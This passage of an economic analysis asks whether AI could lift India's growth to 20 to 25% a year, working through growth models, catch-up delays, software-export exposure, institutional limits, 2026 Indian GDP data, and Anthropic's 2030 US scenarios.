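Davidson argued that for most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth therefore sped up, taking thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. AI could restore it, since higher output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible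 too.

His result depends on AI replacing people in nearly all work, including research. In that case output depends only on capital, and Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives the growth rate as

g = s × q − δ

where s is the share of output a country invests, q is the yearly output from each unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out. A widely used estimate of 18% growth under full automation, by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, has investment at 56% of output, q at 0.5 and wear at 10%.

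With the investment, capital and wear assumed for India in the growth accounting above, the formula gives annual growth of 5.7%. If robots did all of India's work but produced no more per rupee than its present capital does, growth would therefore be lower than it is today. To reach 20% with the same investment, India would have to get about 2.3 times as much output from each rupee of capital.

That may be possible if AI keeps improving the machines. But explosive growth would then need robots that are cheap and productive as well as capable. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research might not. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would automate research first, so India's growth would depend on how soon its inventions became machines that Indian firms could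 afford.

Newer models describe the same feedback in more detail. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, links investment in computing to automation and growth. *On Not Feeling the AGI* reports that GATE's default settings add roughly 30 percentage points to yearly growth but leave out regulation and social resistance. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a 2026 model in which AI workers raise output both directly and by helping with research. India could copy many of the resulting ideas at little cost but would still have to pay for the equipment.

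The Foundation for American Innovation objects that models of this kind are very sensitive to the return on extra capital. If doubling capital yields slightly less than double the output, growth eventually slows, and if it yields slightly more, growth accelerates toward infinity. Defenders reply that new ideas can make up for falling returns. But ideas are getting harder to find, and the foundation cites an estimate that American research productivity halves every 13 years.

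In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set out three possible paths for the United States up to 2030, without saying how likely each one is.

| Scenario | Share of tasks done with AI in 2030 | US growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 30% | 15.4% |

By their estimate, the share was about 1.4% in mid-2026. The extreme scenario therefore requires the share to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years, while AI more than doubles productivity on each task it is used for.

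The scenarios assume that AI affects only office, sales and professional work, which employs 62% of American workers. If such work is half as important to India's economy and Indian firms adopt AI as fast as American ones, the extreme scenario would add nearly 7 percentage points to India's growth, half of what it adds to America's. That would bring India's growth to about 14%. AI that can't do physical work would therefore probably leave India short of Amodei's range, even on assumptions far beyond most economists' forecasts.

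### The case for small effects

The smallest estimates come from a simple product:

productivity gain ≈ share of work affected × average cost saving

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's work it affects, by value, by the cost savings on that work. For example, if AI makes 5% of the work 15% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.75% in total. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that he found less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over a decade. They add that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year.

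Such an estimate depends on how much work AI can do and whether that changes. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* fairly criticizes an estimate of about 1% for the United States over a decade for in effect assuming that AI stays at its 2023 abilities. Latham-Proença cites measurements by the research group METR in which the length of software task that AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months.

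The method gives a smaller gain for India than for America at any given level of AI, because so many Indians do farm work or other physical jobs. It also leaves out industries that AI might create, as do NITI Aayog's and Orlik's task-by-task estimates.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti expect AI to speed up growth gradually. They treat production as a chain of necessary tasks, as in Amodei's example of planes and pilots, where the slowest tasks limit how fast the whole chain can go.

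They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, it can't do so very well. If AI provided unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise American output by only about 2%. If AI made half of all paid work, which makes up a third of GDP, unlimited and free, output would rise by 50%, or by 18% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

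If software and related services are 7.5% of India's economy, making them limitless would raise Indian output by about 8% with σ at 0.5, or 3% with σ at 0.3. That is at most about a year's normal growth. The formula also gives the share of India's economy that AI would have to make limitless within ten years to raise annual growth from 7% to the 20 to 25% Amodei suggested.

| Average growth over ten years | Share of the economy needed (σ = 0.5) | Share needed (σ = 0.3) |
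|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 93% |
| 25% | 79% | 97% |

These shares are somewhat too high, because people whose work AI took over could move to the remaining tasks and speed those up. Still, AI would have to transform farming, construction and transport as well as office work.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated American growth. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the vast majority of weak links must be automated before growth accelerates.

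Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this is the main reason the two groups disagree, because economists see bottlenecks as serious constraints. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's analysis but expects automation to come sooner, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Bayesian Investor and Jones disagree largely about how soon machines will take over the last human tasks, which past data can't settle.

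India probably has more weak links than America. An Indian factory with excellent software may still lose a day's work to a power cut. But India also lacks expertise, especially outside the big cities, and AI could relieve that shortage more cheaply than training millions of specialists. India can also import some of what it can't make well, so a weakness in one industry doesn't have to hold back all the others. Under the weak-links argument, then, AI could help India more than America for a while, until poor roads, a lack of electricity or some other shortage limits growth.

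### A model of delayed catch-up

Latham-Proença's note is the technical companion to Coefficient Giving's post, which asks what happens to poor countries if AI does bring explosive growth to rich ones. The model begins with a firm that gives a task to a machine when the machine costs less than a worker. As machines get cheaper, firms automate more tasks, first in rich countries and later in poor ones, where workers cost less and machines are harder to buy and run. The delay in years is

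D = h × log₂(R)

where h is the time machine costs take to halve, and R is how many times worse the cost of machines relative to workers is in the poor country. If costs halve every three years and the ratio is ten times worse, the delay is about ten years. Historical evidence roughly supports this. The internet, personal computers and mobile phones reached slow-adopting countries six to eight years after fast-adopting ones, and poorer countries then used them less intensively.

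Automation determines growth through a second equation:

g + δ = (0.02 + δ)^(1−u) × (0.18 + δ)^u

u is the share of today's human tasks that machines have taken over, and δ is the depreciation rate of capital, set at 5%. Growth in rich countries starts at 2% and rises to 7.7% when machines do half of those tasks and 18% when machines do all of them. Full automation takes 15 years in the central case. Latham-Proença takes the 18% from Korinek and Suh, and so assumes explosive growth rather than deriving it.

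Poor countries get the same boost ten years later. Coefficient Giving compares the result to cyclists on a mountain road. The leader reaches the downhill stretch first and pulls away, even though everyone will eventually go down the same slope. Once both have the full boost, B, a delay of D years has divided the poor country's income by

e^(B × D) = e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5

A poor country that adopts AI ten years late therefore has about 80% less income than it would have had without the delay.

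The delayed country still becomes much richer than it was. The table shows the average income of low- and middle-income countries outside China, calculated with Latham-Proença's equations and an ordinary per-person growth rate of 2.5%.

| Path | Income per person after 25 years (start: $4,200) |
|---|---|
| No AI boost (calculated) | about $7,800 |
| AI boost, ten years late (calculated) | about $22,000 |
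| AI boost, no delay (calculated) | about $108,000 |

In the model, AI helps poor countries enormously but still leaves them further behind rich ones. The result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If machines take over only half of human tasks, a ten-year delay reduces income by a factor of 1.8 instead of 5.

India might wait less than ten years, because it has more engineers and better digital systems than most poor countries. If its cost ratio were only four times worse than America's, the delay would last six years and divide its income by 2.6.

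India's ordinary growth is also much faster than the average for poor countries. Adding the full 16-point boost to India's 7% gives 23%, within Amodei's range. But with a ten-year delay, India would first reach 20% about 22 years after the takeoff began in rich countries. With a 2027 start there, India would reach 20% around 2049, or around 2044 if the delay were five years.

This sum also depends on India's usual 7% growth continuing underneath the boost. Part of that 7% comes from the process Patel thinks AI will end. If the whole 7% disappeared, India's growth would peak at 16%. Latham-Proença leaves out trade and capital flows between countries, so the model can't show whether foreign robots would undercut Indian exporters or foreign demand would help them.

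Coefficient Giving describes four possible outcomes after an initial widening of the gap between rich and poor countries. The gap could stay as it is, shrink as the boost fades, keep growing, or close because poor countries grow faster. The last outcome would require growth to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy, rather than from expensive machines.

### India's software and back-office exports

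India's catch-up growth has come more from office work than from manufacturing. From the 1990s, Indian companies employed underused graduates to work on imported computers and sold their work to American and European companies. The earnings helped pay for imported oil and machinery. This is the mechanism Patel described, with programmers instead of factory workers, and AI is already good at programming.

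Suppose an American programmer costs $100 an hour, an equally good Indian one costs $30, and a project takes 1,000 hours. Sending it to India saves the client $70,000. If AI cuts the project to 100 hours, the saving falls to $7,000, which may not be worth the trouble of managing a team on the other side of the world. The Indian firm's income from the project falls from $30,000 to $3,000, so it needs ten times as many projects to earn the same amount.

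Cheaper software could lead companies to order far more of it, including projects that weren't worth paying for before. In the February interview, Patel said he did not yet see "a renaissance of software" from AI coding tools. Amodei agreed that complicated jobs slow things down, but still expected the effect to be very fast.

Amodei said companies adopt AI slowly because they have to change security permissions, rewrite old software, get approval from lawyers and reorganise how people work. This could help India. As Tom Orlik pointed out, Indian IT firms already do this kind of work for their clients, and with AI each employee could do much more of it.

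But this work could run out. Amodei told Patel that AI would first write most of the code, then do most of an engineer's other tasks, while engineers moved on to managing the AI. The last stage he described was "90% less demand for SWEs [software engineers], which I think will happen", though he gave no date for it. Six days later in New Delhi, he named India's technical ability as a reason to expect record growth.

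These statements are compatible if India's engineers stop selling their hours to foreign clients and start using AI to build things for India. The country would gain from cheap software in its hospitals, farms and small businesses. But Indian customers have much less money than American ones, so the engineers would have to create a lot of value to replace the lost income.

The direct effect on growth would be smaller than the effect on the engineers. If software and related services started at 7.5% of GDP and shrank by half over ten years, while everything else grew at 7% a year, India's overall growth would average about 6.4% a year. If they grew by 20% a year instead, it would average about 8.6%. The 6.4% estimate leaves out losses to the shops, builders and landlords who depend on programmers' salaries, and the loss of export earnings that pay for imports.

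Few studies isolate AI's effect on these exports, so the closest evidence comes from American companies and workers on the buying side. Korinek and colleagues judge that AI's effects on American jobs have so far been muted, with mixed evidence on starting wages in the most exposed occupations. They say the effects may stay small, or a much larger change may have only just begun. India's Economic Survey found that after 2022, American office employment began to grow less for a given rise in output.

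In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, employment in American office and professional work falls by 21.5% between mid-2026 and 2030, and wages in that work end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. In the substantial scenario, employment falls by 3.9%. American companies cutting their own office staff would probably buy less office work from India too, although some might send more of their remaining work there to save money.

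Wages in the other occupations, such as building and repair work, are 34% higher in the extreme scenario, because mental work has become cheap while physical work is still scarce. *What will AI do to global inequality* uses the Heckscher–Ohlin model of trade, in which countries export goods that use whatever they have in abundance. By that logic, an India with cheap AI and no affordable robots should export more manufactured goods, because it has many people who can do physical work. Its factory workers could then be a bigger advantage than its programmers, the reverse of what Amodei suggested.

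### Whether knowledge is what India lacks

All of these arguments assume that poor countries would grow faster with more intelligence or better machines. Critics have long replied that much of the necessary knowledge is already available, but bad government prevents people from using it.

Schram (2024) argued against Amodei's original 20% figure in *The AI Development Fallacy*, published within a month of Amodei's essay. Like Imam and Temple, he argued that a technology can spread widely without raising productivity much. He gave the example of the mobile internet, which people lacked the schooling, infrastructure and political power to use fully. He also thought AI was least likely to solve problems such as corruption, and might help authoritarian rulers watch and manipulate their citizens.

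Schram overstates his case when he counts the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops from the 1960s, among the grand plans that fell short, because it helped India grow enough grain for itself. India's payment system UPI, which depended on mobile phones, was also a success. But the government supported both. It bought grain at guaranteed prices and helped create UPI as a system that every bank could join.

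The Foundation for American Innovation offers more direct evidence. When people move from poor countries to the United States, their wages immediately close at least 40% of the gap with those of Americans. Moving doesn't change what they know, so something about the place must make them more productive. That could be better machines, better-run companies or better laws, so the comparison doesn't prove that institutions are the cause. But it suggests that giving an Indian worker an excellent AI adviser would close only part of the gap.

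The history of catch-up growth supports the same conclusion. China's boom began after 1978, when its government let farmers sell part of their harvest and allowed foreign companies in. India's growth picked up in the decades around 1991, when the government removed many of the permits that businesses needed to expand or import. In both countries, much of the technology that companies then adopted had existed abroad for years.

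AI could make such reforms easier to design and might help overworked courts get through their cases. But many of India's remaining obstacles persist because somebody benefits from them. Officials who take bribes for permits already know how to issue them faster, and state governments that avoid changing their land laws usually understand the economics but fear how voters would react.

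## India's economy and the AI forecasts, March to December 2026

India's economy grew by 7.9% year on year in July–September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *India’s GDP growth beats forecasts as consumers keep spending* (2026), after growing by 7.8% in April–June. These are the only two full quarters since Amodei spoke for which figures exist so far. Growth was also 7.8% in October–December 2025, the last full quarter before the summit, as PTI's *Economy grows by 7.8 pc in Q3 of FY26* reported.

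India's economy held up through a difficult year. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, nine days after the New Delhi session, and India imports most of its oil. Brent crude had fallen from an October peak by the end of November but still cost about $95 a barrel. The summer rains were also poor, and farming grew by only 2.1% in July–September, while manufacturing grew by 9.3%.

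Xinhua's *India's GDP grows 7.9 pct in Q2 FY2026-27* (2026) put nominal growth at 12.5% in July–September, up from 8.4% a year earlier. Inflation accounts for the whole increase, since real growth slipped from 8.1% to 7.9% over the same period. Dividing nominal by real growth shows that prices across the economy rose by about 4.3%, compared with 0.3% the year before.

### A new way of counting

The government also changed how it measures GDP. On 27 February it moved the base year, whose prices it uses to calculate real growth, from 2011–12 to 2022–23 (India's fiscal year runs from April to March). The World Bank's *April 2026 India Development Update Executive Summary* (2026) notes that the revision lowered nominal GDP because statisticians had reassessed the size of the informal economy.

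The new series also uses double deflation for manufacturing, which removes price changes from a factory's inputs and output separately, according to the government press office's *Understanding Q1 2026-27 GDP Estimates* (PIB, 2026). Suppose a plastics maker buys ₹60 of oil-based materials and sells ₹100 of buckets, adding ₹40 of value. If the materials then cost ₹66 and nothing else changes, the value added falls to ₹34. Adjusting only for the price of buckets would show a 15% fall in real value added, although the factory makes as many buckets as before. Double deflation shows no change, so it is a better method in a year of expensive oil.

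The Indian government estimated 2025–26 growth at 7.4% in January and 7.6% in February. By the end of August, it had revised the figure from 7.7% to 7.8%, according to the Press Information Bureau, for a total increase of 0.4 percentage points in eight months. In the IMF's simulations for emerging Asia, AI adds at most about 0.3 points a year to productivity growth, so revisions to the growth estimate could easily obscure a gain of that size.

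Critics also questioned the April–June figure. Hindustan Times' *India weathered global storm better than its peers, says IMF* (2026) argued that the IMF's favourable view of the economy should end the controversy. That view is weak evidence for the figure, since the IMF bases its forecasts largely on official data. But even an error of two or three percentage points would leave growth far below 20%.

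### Forecasts for the next year

Forecasters became more optimistic about India during 2026. Outlook Business' *IMF Raises India Growth to 6.5% Despite West Asia Conflict* reported in April that the IMF thought lower American tariffs would help India more than the war would hurt it. In August, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, forecast growth of 6.7%, according to The New Indian Express' *RBI keeps repo rate at 5.25%, projects 6.7% GDP growth* (2026). It has raised its forecast twice since then, most recently to 7.5% on 4 December, according to IANS's *RBI raises GDP growth forecast to 7.5 pc for FY27* (2026).

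| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Growth in 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | IMF | 6.4% |
| April 2026 | IMF | 6.5% |
| July 2026 | IMF | 6.4% |
| August 2026 | RBI | 6.7% |
| October 2026 | IMF | 7.0% |
| October 2026 | RBI | 7.1% |
| December 2026 | RBI | 7.5% |

The IMF attributed its October forecast increase to strong demand at home, busy service industries, a young population and continued reforms, according to The Pioneer's *IMF raises India’s FY27 growth forecast to 7%* (2026). It did not list AI as a reason. Neither the IMF nor the RBI expects growth to speed up in 2027–28. The IMF forecasts another 7.0%, according to The New Indian Express's *India’s growth outlook strengthens as IMF projects 7% expansion for two years* (2026), and the RBI expects 7.2 to 7.3% in the first half of the year.

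AI did affect the IMF's view of other countries. In the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), demand for AI lifts growth in countries in the AI supply chain, while the war holds back energy importers. The lift from AI comes from selling equipment to AI companies, whereas Amodei described AI making the rest of the economy more productive.

Rising inflation is also a hint that AI is not yet making Indian workers much more productive, since large productivity gains could let companies meet rising demand without raising prices so fast. Core inflation, which leaves out food and fuel, rose from 3.7% at the start of the year to 4.5% in October. The RBI now expects overall inflation of 5.3% for the fiscal year, according to Business Today's *RBI MPC* (2026), and has raised its main interest rate to 6% to slow price rises. Expensive oil explains some of the increase in core inflation,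 because it raises transport and packaging costs. But the RBI also named strong economic activity and rapid credit growth as risks, which suggests that demand was close to the limit of what the economy could produce.

### What ten months can show

Amodei gave no date for 20 to 25% growth, so none of this refutes him. Given the rough timetable he described to Patel, he should have expected ordinary growth in 2026.

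A little probability shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose someone gave the 20 to 25% scenario a 10% chance in February, and thought that even if it was right, there was only a 5% chance that faster growth would show up by September. After seeing no acceleration, that person should lower the 10% to

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 9.5%

India's good economic results in 2026 are no evidence for Amodei's figure. His claim implied so little about its first ten months that growth in that period can't count much for or against it. The results would matter far more if he had said that growth would take off within a year.

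The data are more useful for establishing the starting point. In the revised figures, India's economy grew 7.3% in 2023–24, 7.2% in 2024–25 and 7.8% in 2025–26, before most of its workers had begun to use AI. This is another reason to think that NITI Aayog's 5.7% baseline was too low, although a few good years don't determine India's average growth until 2035.

India's growth rate would have to rise by about 12 percentage points to reach 20%, the bottom of Amodei's range. That would take about 400 years at the long-run acceleration estimated in the Indian central bank's lecture, 0.03 points a year. Amodei's range therefore requires a sharp break with the past, and no such break had begun by September.

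### Software and data centres

A break would probably appear first in software, which has the workers Amodei admired and is the industry most exposed if AI replaces the services India exports. The part of the economy that includes finance, property, IT and professional services grew by 11.8% in July–September, according to Xinhua, making it one of the fastest-growing.

That figure makes a collapse in Indian software output unlikely. If the group produces about a quarter of GDP and software produces 7.5%, software is 30% of the group. With no growth in software, the rest of the group would have had to grow by about 17%. But software could have grown slowly while banks did well, since credit was expanding fast. The figure also measures output, not employment, so it would be just as high if software companies were doing more work with fewer new graduates.

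The evidence of faster growth is stronger for manufacturing. The sector grew by more than 9% in both quarters, compared with 5.5% a year in the four years to March 2026. Factories use AI much less than software companies do, so AI is an unlikely cause. Lower American tariffs and strong spending within India are simpler explanations.

Investment grew faster still, by 11.9% in April–June and 10.4% in July–September. The Straits Times reported that private firms were spending more on long-term projects, from data centres to metals. If investment grows by 10.4% a year and GDP by 7.9%, investment's share of GDP rises from 32% to about 32.7% in a year. At that pace it would take around 15 years to reach 45%, China's level at the height of its boom.

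Building a data centre adds less to India's GDP than it costs, because GDP excludes imports. If a company spends $1 billion on one, including $600 million on imported chips and cooling equipment, GDP rises by only $400 million. Once the centre is running, the value it adds counts towards India's GDP even if a foreign company owns it and takes the profits home. A large enough building programme could therefore raise India's GDP growth by more than it raised growth in Indian incomes.

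In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recommended data centres to governments, saying that more countries could take part in the AI revolution by helping to build them, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026). But the growth forecast in the same speech was for the United States.

### Clark's $44 trillion

Amodei doesn't seem to have repeated his figure for India since February, so the closest follow-up is Clark's forecast for the United States. At the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok on 17 October, Clark said that one of Anthropic's economic models projected American output of $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion now. In Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026), he concedes that the number "sounds very outlandish" but says it follows if the technology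 keeps getting better.

Spread over four years, the increase comes to

(44 / 30)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 10.0% a year

That rate is adjusted for inflation, and it is the one Amodei had wondered about for rich countries when he was in New Delhi. International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP* (2026) traces Clark's number to Anthropic's scenarios for 2030, and the company's *What will our economic future look like?* puts the exact figure at $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices.

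The $44 trillion figure comes from the most extreme of the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, who write that their scenarios "are not predictions". In the other two, American output reaches $34.1 trillion or $36.3 trillion. AI keeps improving in all three, but reaching $44 trillion would also require companies to adopt AI very quickly and AI to do most of the work by itself.

In the model, American output rises by 40% from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. That averages about 10% a year, but growth starts near its usual 2% and ends above 15%. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027, so it would be hard to tell from GDP through most of that year which scenario the country was in.

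Clark's total also includes growth that would happen anyway. Without AI, output in the model would be about $33.5 trillion in 2030, so AI adds roughly $11 trillion, or 32%. 财联社 attributed all the growth to AI in its headline, crediting it with raising American GDP by nearly 50%.

### How the model reaches 15%

Korinek and colleagues multiply two shares to estimate how much work AI does. The first is the share of the economy's tasks on which AI could be put to real use. They set it at 14% for mid-2026, using data on what people do with Claude. The second is how often people actually use AI for those tasks, which they set at 10%, drawing on American business surveys:

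0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4% of all tasks

For 2030 they raise the first share to 50% and the second to 60%, which gives 30% of all tasks. The starting values are based on measurements, but the 2030 values are assumptions. The 10% average growth follows from those assumptions, so its match with Amodei's number doesn't confirm that he was right.

They also assume that AI does 90% of this work without a person and that no new kinds of office work appear. A great deal of new equipment also has to be available, and by 2030 the country has 56% more capital than it would have had without AI. In a version where capital expands much more slowly, AI raises output by 21% instead of 32%. India starts with less capital, so the slower version may be the better guide to what the same technology could do there.

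In Bangkok, Clark defended the number by saying that AI was greatly speeding up scientific discovery, and that growth on this scale would need new industries and inventions. But discovery contributes almost nothing in the model he was citing. In the model, AI raises the country's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and other physical work. The growth comes from automating office work that people already do. Korinek and colleagues think they probably underestimated the effect of discovery, and several economists who reviewed the model said the same. If so, Clark may be right about science, but his $44 trillion estimate includes almost none of the growth that discovery would bring.

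Other reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. In August, Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. With the typical answers as inputs, the model projected growth of about 5% in 2030. Only around a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

Even there, most workers would not share in the boom. Wages fall from 60% to 45% of national income while output rises by a third, so total pay in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and practically all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Indian workers could face the same problem, and many of the owners might live abroad.

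### A slower pace

In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. In a second part, published in November, he opposed a general pause but proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

This would slow the process that Clark's number depends on. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, and Amodei's proposed wait would interrupt that improvement each time a much stronger model appeared. If there were four such models on the way to powerful AI, the waits would add 8 to 12 months. Delaying the extreme scenario by a year would reduce American output in 2030 from $44.4 trillion to about $39 trillion, and average growth from 10% to a little under 7%.

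India's boom, if it came, would start later too. With a one-year delay, the economy would grow at about 7% for one more year before growth reached 20 or 25%. Output at any date during the boom would then be 11 to 14% lower than without the delay. That is a large loss, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in Amodei's timetable, which ranges from one year to ten.

Some of the loss might never occur, because people could keep using existing models during a pause, and Amodei thinks those models could do far more for the economy than they do now. If American companies had to wait a few months between models, Indian hospitals and small businesses would have more time to catch up with the existing ones.

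Amodei's figure of 20 to 25% was for a scenario in which the world handles powerful AI well, and he now thinks this requires more time for testing. If he is right, the slower pace would delay record growth in India somewhat but make it more likely.
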